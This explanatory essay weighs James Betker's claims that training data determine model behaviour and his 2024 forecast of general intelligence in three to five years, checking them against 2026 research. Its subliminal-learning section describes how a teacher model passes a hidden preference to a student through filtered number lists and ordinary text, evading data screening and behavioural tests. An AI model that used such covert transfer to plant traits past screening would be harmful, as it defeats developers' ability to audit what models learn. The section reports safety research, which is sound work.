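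A thousand pictures is very few, and Betker was talking about models trained on far more. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that designs agree better as the data grow, but they also show a problem with his conditions. Models agreed at both extremes. When a network had far more capacity than its data required, every model copied the training set, and when the data exceeded the network's capacity, the models made the same new pictures. If "enough weights" has no upper limit, the result is copying. Large image generators avoid this because their datasets are enormous and their training stops well short of a perfect fit.

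Researchers haven't settled why models fill the gaps between examples so sensibly. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, sorts the proposed explanations into five kinds. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining which functions a network can represent and the optimizer as selecting one of them. On that account, two of the factors that Betker dismissed affect how models generalize, and he may have overlooked this because successful image generators use broadly similar architectures and optimizers.

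### Subliminal learning

A stranger challenge comes from a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that a language model can pass on a preference through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

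Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the teacher and student started from different random weights. They explained this with a theorem: if two networks start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction. Training on the same numbers would then pass a preference for cats to one student but not another, so the dataset alone wouldn't determine what a student learns.

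One reply is that the effect is too fragile to support many conclusions about training in general. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's size is called its rank. In one series of experiments, the student mentioned wolves in 1 percent of its answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512, compared with 9 percent before training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It nearly vanished at rank 32 when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training.

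Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute this. They produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, though they needed a much higher learning rate with a simple optimizer. They also showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. Pythia comes in versions with different random starting weights, different orderings of the pretraining data, or both, so the team could vary what teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how far those students exceeded their matched controls.

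| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Part of this evidence supports Betker. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched them only in how often each number occurred, and in Pythia these retained 40 to 92 percent of the effect between identical models. A good part of the preference was therefore in the data distribution and could in principle be found by statistical analysis. In OLMo, another family of open models, the preference rose slightly more in students that shared the teacher's pretraining text but not its starting weights than in students that shared only the weights.

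Yet the gap between 35.3 and 1.9 points is hard to reconcile with "nothing else". The students in those two rows came from models trained on the same text in the same order, and they then trained on numbers produced in the same way. The main difference was whether their random starting weights matched the teacher's. Betker can fairly answer that this brief extra training was much shorter than his "long enough" condition requires. But developers often adjust finished models this way, so the exception covers a good deal of ordinary practice.

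### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining the examples exist before the model does, whereas in RL the model produces its own. Betker gave his account of this in March 2025, in *The Paradigm*, without returning to what he had written in 2023. A model trained by RL, he explained, is "no longer learning to model a distribution of data" but learning a policy, a way of choosing actions. For a language model each token is an action, and the text it receives from users or tools is what it observes. The resulting chain of actions and observations is a trajectory. If τ is a trajectory, R(τ) its reward and π the policy, training seeks to maximize

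J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π

In the pretraining formula, the target distribution is fixed, but here the average is taken over a distribution that depends on the policy. Each improvement to the policy therefore changes the examples the model learns from next.

Betker thought error correction was the most important product of this process. Imitation teaches a model what competent people do in the situations they usually get into. Sooner or later the model makes a mistake that no competent person would have made, which puts it in a situation its data don't cover. By my arithmetic, not Betker's, a model that errs on 1 percent of steps and never recovers has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. RL exposes a model to the consequences of its own mistakes and rewards it for recovering from them. Betker saw the result in reasoning models, which use words like "but"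 and "maybe" as cues to recheck their work.

Betker concluded that models trained only by imitation will probably never correct errors reliably at every level. This may be too strong, because the web has many debugging sessions and retracted proofs, and developers can record experts recovering from a model's mistakes. He is right on the narrower point that nobody can write down in advance every mistake a future model will make.

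The rest of the post describes how practice turns deliberate effort into habit. People learn a task slowly, with planning and review, until they can type or pour water without thinking, and Betker believed that policies acquire similar "subroutines". Developers used to run this cycle by hand. They released a model, labeled its good and bad behavior, and trained the next one on the labels. He expected models to take over this work. RL would produce large amounts of high-quality text for pretraining a better model, which would then be ready for RL on harder problems, so he wasn't worried about a shortage of data. He saw two extremely difficult obstacles to solving any task of interest: giving models precise enough access to the world, and reliably measuring whether they have succeeded.

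This cycle is one way to defend the 2023 claim, since the results of current RL become part of later datasets. A quicker way is to define "data" more broadly. The blog post *the data scaling hypothesis* defines it as any information from outside the model, including the rewards an agent receives, and Morris similarly counts verifiers as a data source.

Whether this rescues the claim depends on what the wider category includes. If it includes the trajectories, the claim is nearly empty, because the trajectories are themselves the model's behavior. If it includes only the tasks and the rewards, the claim still has content, because it implies that different architectures trained on the same ones will end up acting alike. But the mathematics that made this plausible for pretraining no longer applies, because a reward can have many best solutions, while cross-entropy has only one. For example,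 if two routes through a maze are equally short, a model that always turns left and one that always turns right both earn the maximum reward, and chance or architecture may determine which one training produces.

Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the pretrained model π₀. This restores a single best policy:

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β)

In the maze, the model would now keep whatever preference for left or right it had acquired in pretraining. This is the most favorable case for Betker, because the ideal policy depends only on the pretrained model, the tasks and the rewards, including the size of the penalty. If the pretraining data determined π₀, information from outside the network would fully determine the ideal policy. But training can reinforce only the trajectories a model samples, and both the network's design and chance early in training affect which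 ones it samples. Real runs may therefore stay far from the ideal policy for reasons that neither the tasks nor the rewards explain.

### What the claim would mean for safety

If Betker is largely right, developers who want to predict a model's behavior should study its training data before studying its architecture, and those who want to remove a dangerous ability should start by removing the examples that teach it. Changing the architecture would do little to correct bad behavior if the new model were trained on the same text.

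Subliminal learning suggests that such screening is harder than it sounds. In those experiments, the filters kept animals out of the lists of numbers, but the student still acquired the preference. Tang and colleagues found the same with a common method for training small models, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word. They screened the text for the target animal and related words, and the preference still passed to the student. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, also removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

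Testing the teacher wouldn't have been enough either. Tang and colleagues had given it the preference by training it on invented documents. When they moved the key statements from the end of each document to the beginning, the resulting teacher was about as biased but passed on much less of its bias. Asking both teachers about their favorite animals would therefore have made them seem equally risky. The difference came from the training documents, which supports Betker's advice to look at the data, but the documents' subject matter would not have revealed it.

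## The forecast of general intelligence in three to five years

A year after his post about datasets, Betker estimated that AI would become generally intelligent in three to five years. He wrote in *General Intelligence (2024)*, posted on June 3, 2024, that people in the field like to make such predictions and that he had always wanted to write his own down. The short post defines what he was predicting and shows how he added up the time, so readers can check each part of the estimate.

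### What would count

In Betker's view, a generally intelligent entity combines three ingredients:

- A way to observe and act on a complex environment. He says this "typically" means embodiment, the ability to perceive and act on the physical world.
- A robust world model, the knowledge of that environment that allows quick and fairly accurate predictions. In people, we call this intuition.
- A mechanism for system 2 thinking, or slow, deliberate reasoning, about any topic.

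An agent with all three starts from an objective, reasons about ways to achieve it, picks the best idea and makes a plan. It takes an action and compares the result with its world model's prediction. It then revises the plan, sometimes after updating the world model, and repeats the cycle. Betker considers an agent generally intelligent if it can repeat this cycle coherently over long periods, toward any objective.

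The agent doesn't have to succeed, since some objectives are too hard. Suppose someone asks two agents to cure Alzheimer's disease. One spends a year running experiments and changing its approach in response to the results, but fails. The other writes an expert summary of existing research and loses track of the project within hours. Only the first would qualify. It's hard to measure whether an agent meets this standard. Betker doesn't say how long a "long period" is, and when an agent fails, observers may disagree about whether it lost track of the objective or the task was impossible.

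*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models using tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. Ten abilities, such as reasoning, vision and working memory, count for 10 percent each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 percent in early 2029, within Betker's range, but two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the models had made no progress on memory storage.

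A machine can meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. A chatbot with a perfect score would be AGI by their standard but not the "generally intelligent, embodied agent" that Betker was forecasting. A clumsy household robot that pursued its goals for months might meet Betker's definition but fail theirs because it couldn't do algebra. Google DeepMind has a third standard, which Todd describes as a ladder in *Do we already have AGI?*. An AI becomes "competent AGI" when it outperforms half of skilled humans across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In their 2025 update, DeepMind's researchers still placed AI one rung lower, at "emerging AGI".

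Betker's word "typically" also allows for exceptions. If a computer counts as a complex environment, a software agent could qualify without a body. He probably had robots in mind, though, since his section on embodiment is mostly about them.

### The timetable

Betker considered world models "basically solved". He gave reasoning two to three years and embodiment one to two, and thought that researchers could work on both at once. They would then need another one to two years to put the ingredients together and build the cycle. If R, E and I are the times for reasoning, embodiment and integration, the total is

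T = max(R, E) + I

The shortest total is max(2, 1) + 1 = 3 years and the longest is max(3, 2) + 2 = 5 years.

| Part of the forecast | Estimate | Window | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 2–3 years | June 2026 to June 2027 | Open, but the first reasoning models came early |
| Embodiment | 1–2 years | June 2025 to June 2026 | Closed without a clear success |
| General intelligence | 3–5 years | June 2027 to June 2029 | Not yet begun |

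Betker leaned toward three years for the arrival of something he would personally call AGI. He allowed "a few more years" of refinement to convince skeptics like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. R&D World quotes Marcus as saying that AI systems "do stupid things all the time", such as failing to label the parts of an elephant. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which gives some idea of what might persuade him.

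Embodiment never affects the total in Betker's sum, because his slowest estimate for it equals his fastest estimate for reasoning. But reasoning came early, so the date now depends mainly on robots. The three-year forecast needed both reasoning and robots by June 2026. Under the five-year forecast, robots could be ready as late as June 2028 if integration takes one year, or June 2027 if it takes two.

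### World models and the intelligence of a cat

Betker suspected that the world models of 2024 were already good enough for a generally intelligent agent. He expected them to become more robust as companies spent more on scaling them. He also thought a model could improve its knowledge by reasoning about what it observed in the real world, as animals do, though AI researchers had barely tried this.

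Betker was answering Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who often said that AI had not yet reached the intelligence of a cat. Betker agreed that language models lacked some basic knowledge that every cat has. But he said they could learn it if they could improve themselves through experience, and that transformers could do this "with the right ingredients".

LeCun was still unconvinced in early 2025, when he said that larger language models alone would never reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence took a similar view. Betker's recipe also called for reasoning and experience of the world, so the disagreement is mainly over whether a transformer can learn from experience as an animal does.

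One test comes close to that question. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore, guess the goal and plan, much as in Betker's cycle. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in 2026, people had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent, as The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July, GPT-6 at 99.95 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent in November. Models score higher for finishing in fewer actions, so they can't do well by trying everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the foundation's human baseline.

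Memory accounted for some of the improvement. OpenAI raised one model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it got too long. The company estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

These results are strong evidence for Betker's claim that transformers can learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. They are weaker evidence for the comparison with a cat, because what a model learns during a game stays in the text it is working from and is lost afterward unless someone saves it, whereas a cat that learns to open a door can still do it next week. GPT-5's score of zero on long-term memory storage remains the best reason to doubt that world models were "basically solved" in 2024.

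### Reasoning

Betker wrote in the post that there was no "well known" way to achieve system 2 thinking, though he was quite confident that transformers and existing computers were enough. Three months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by RL to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Betker worked at OpenAI and may have known about the project. If he did, his estimate of two to three years probably included the time needed to make a first version good enough to drive his cycle.

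In March 2025, Betker wrote in *The Paradigm* that reasoning models had overtaken purely imitative ones on every benchmark he knew of. He was especially struck that a model that learned to "think hard" about mathematics and programming also did much better on tests of law, biology and economics. This transfer matters because his definition of general intelligence requires reasoning about arbitrary topics.

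Two months later, in *Vibe Coding* (2025), he described a session with o3, one of o1's successors. He asked it for a new algorithm for an advanced machine-learning project, then had it write the program and the tests. In two hours it produced work he expected to spend two days testing and understanding. Betker still ran the tests, passed the errors back and gave general guidance, so he was doing part of the cycle himself. He wondered whether people would soon be unable to verify such work.

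Mathematical results from 2026 leave little doubt that models can reason deeply about some subjects. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, and within a day the proof had been written in Lean, a language for checking proofs. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, which its research system had found on the third day of a run.

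Critics of the forecast can reply that a proof is unusually easy to check. RL works best when a computer can check the answers, and Betker had named measuring success as one of two remaining obstacles. But he required only reasoning "sufficiently good" for the cycle. By that standard, models' reasoning was largely good enough before the forecast's window opened in June 2026, though they remain much less reliable on tasks that call for judgment.

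### Robots

Betker was most excited about embodiment and planned to spend most of his time on it. He pointed to the company Figure and Unitree's H1, and wrote that robots could now respond to commands such as "get up" and "reach for object". Large models that take in text, sound and images could turn what a robot perceived into such commands. He had also been walking outdoors with GPT-4o, showing it his surroundings through his phone's camera and quizzing it about the physical world. He found it "far from perfect" but surprisingly capable.

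Hostile readers objected that programs of the 1960s already obeyed similar commands in a simulated world of blocks. The comparison is a little unfair, since simulated blocks don't slip or roll away, but it identifies the weak point, which is that understanding "reach for object" is much easier than doing it reliably in a stranger's kitchen. A manufacturer's video can't show that a robot is reliable, because the manufacturer chooses the room, the object and the take. A good test would let outsiders choose the home and the chores and would count every failure.

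The forecast is also vague here. In the body of the post, Betker expected "really impressive progress" within one to two years, a prediction that would be hard to get wrong. In the summary, he gave the same one to two years as the time needed to finish the ingredient. The three-to-five-year timetable depends on this stronger claim.

Betker's forecast window ran from June 2025 to June 2026. In the month it opened, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, Fortune reported. This was only a prediction, but Altman was hardly a pessimist, and his date was later than the latest one Betker had given. The evidence that robots were ready by June 2026 is too weak to count this part of the forecast as a success.

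The assessment is different if a computer counts as an environment. By March 2025, Betker had already listed "operate a computer" among the things laboratories trained models to do, and most of the evidence about long tasks comes from software tasks.

### Work over long periods

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task a model can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers explain that they first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In simplified form, if *t* is the human time, the model's chance of success is

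P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 40-hour horizon may spend far less than 40 hours on a task of that length, because models are often several times faster than people.

METR's older tasks were too short to give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, models could finish tasks of about four work weeks by June 2027, the early end of Betker's range,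 and more than seven work years by June 2029, the late end.

Statisticians have found problems with the measure, but most would not move those dates much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Models find tasks of 2 and 30 minutes almost equally difficult, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Past progress may therefore look more impressive than it was, but outside that range the usual assumption about task length and difficulty holds fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

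A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't fit Betker's definition well. METR counts successes, and Betker asked only for coherent effort, so a model that worked sensibly for a month on an impossible problem would get no credit from METR. The horizon may therefore understate progress. But METR's main tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while Betker's agent would have to choose its own plan and judge its own results.

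Models do worse at that kind of work. METR also asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that misjudges its results will revise its plan badly, so these findings suggest that Betker's cycle doesn't yet work well over long periods, even in software.

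AI itself might speed up the remaining work. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If integration also went twice as fast, Betker's estimate of one to two years would fall to six to twelve months, though faster research wouldn't necessarily produce better robot hands.

### How others received the forecast

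The forecast circulated on forums, usually in a shortened form. In a thread called *Prediction*, on the community site of the software company Latenode, a poster wrote that Betker thought a "generally intelligent embodied agent" was about three years away. The poster left out the upper end of his range and didn't cite a source. The replies were skeptical, with estimates of 10 to 15 years, at least a decade, and 15 to 20 years. Some objections concerned consciousness or the ethics of releasing such a system, neither of which Betker mentions in his definition.

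Other critics called the transformer a dead end, arguing that it stores many applications of logic without learning the underlying rules. That objection is less plausible now, because a table of stored examples could not have produced the proofs of 2026 or learned unfamiliar games.

Forecasts like Betker's soon became common among the leaders of AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* records that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 had cut his estimate to three to five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was by then predicting "powerful capabilities" in two to three years. These men weren't all predicting the same thing, so their similar timelines are weak support for Betker's date.

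Betker had been more cautious in October 2023. In *The State of ML in 2023*, he gave no date for general intelligence and sometimes felt that the field was at "just the very start of our journey". GPT-4 failed at designing larger programs and could get stuck in a loop, fixing one bug and then telling him to undo the fix when another appeared. Video models didn't understand cause and effect, and speech models still sounded robotic in conversation. Betker blamed these problems on missing data and a failure to generalize, and thought that more computing power would help with both. Eight months later, he had helped to build GPT-4o, whose conversation impressed him, and he forecast general intelligence in three to five years.

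Betker has not posted a revised estimate on Non_Interactive since. *The Paradigm* describes general problem-solving as a matter of techniques maturing "over the next decade", but it also says a wide variety of useful tasks can be solved "within a short timeframe", so it neither confirms nor withdraws the forecast. In *We Should Slow Down* (August 2026), he expected enormous progress in an extremely short time but again gave no date. He wrote that he had dreamed of AI agents almost nine years earlier but had never been sure that anyone would build them.
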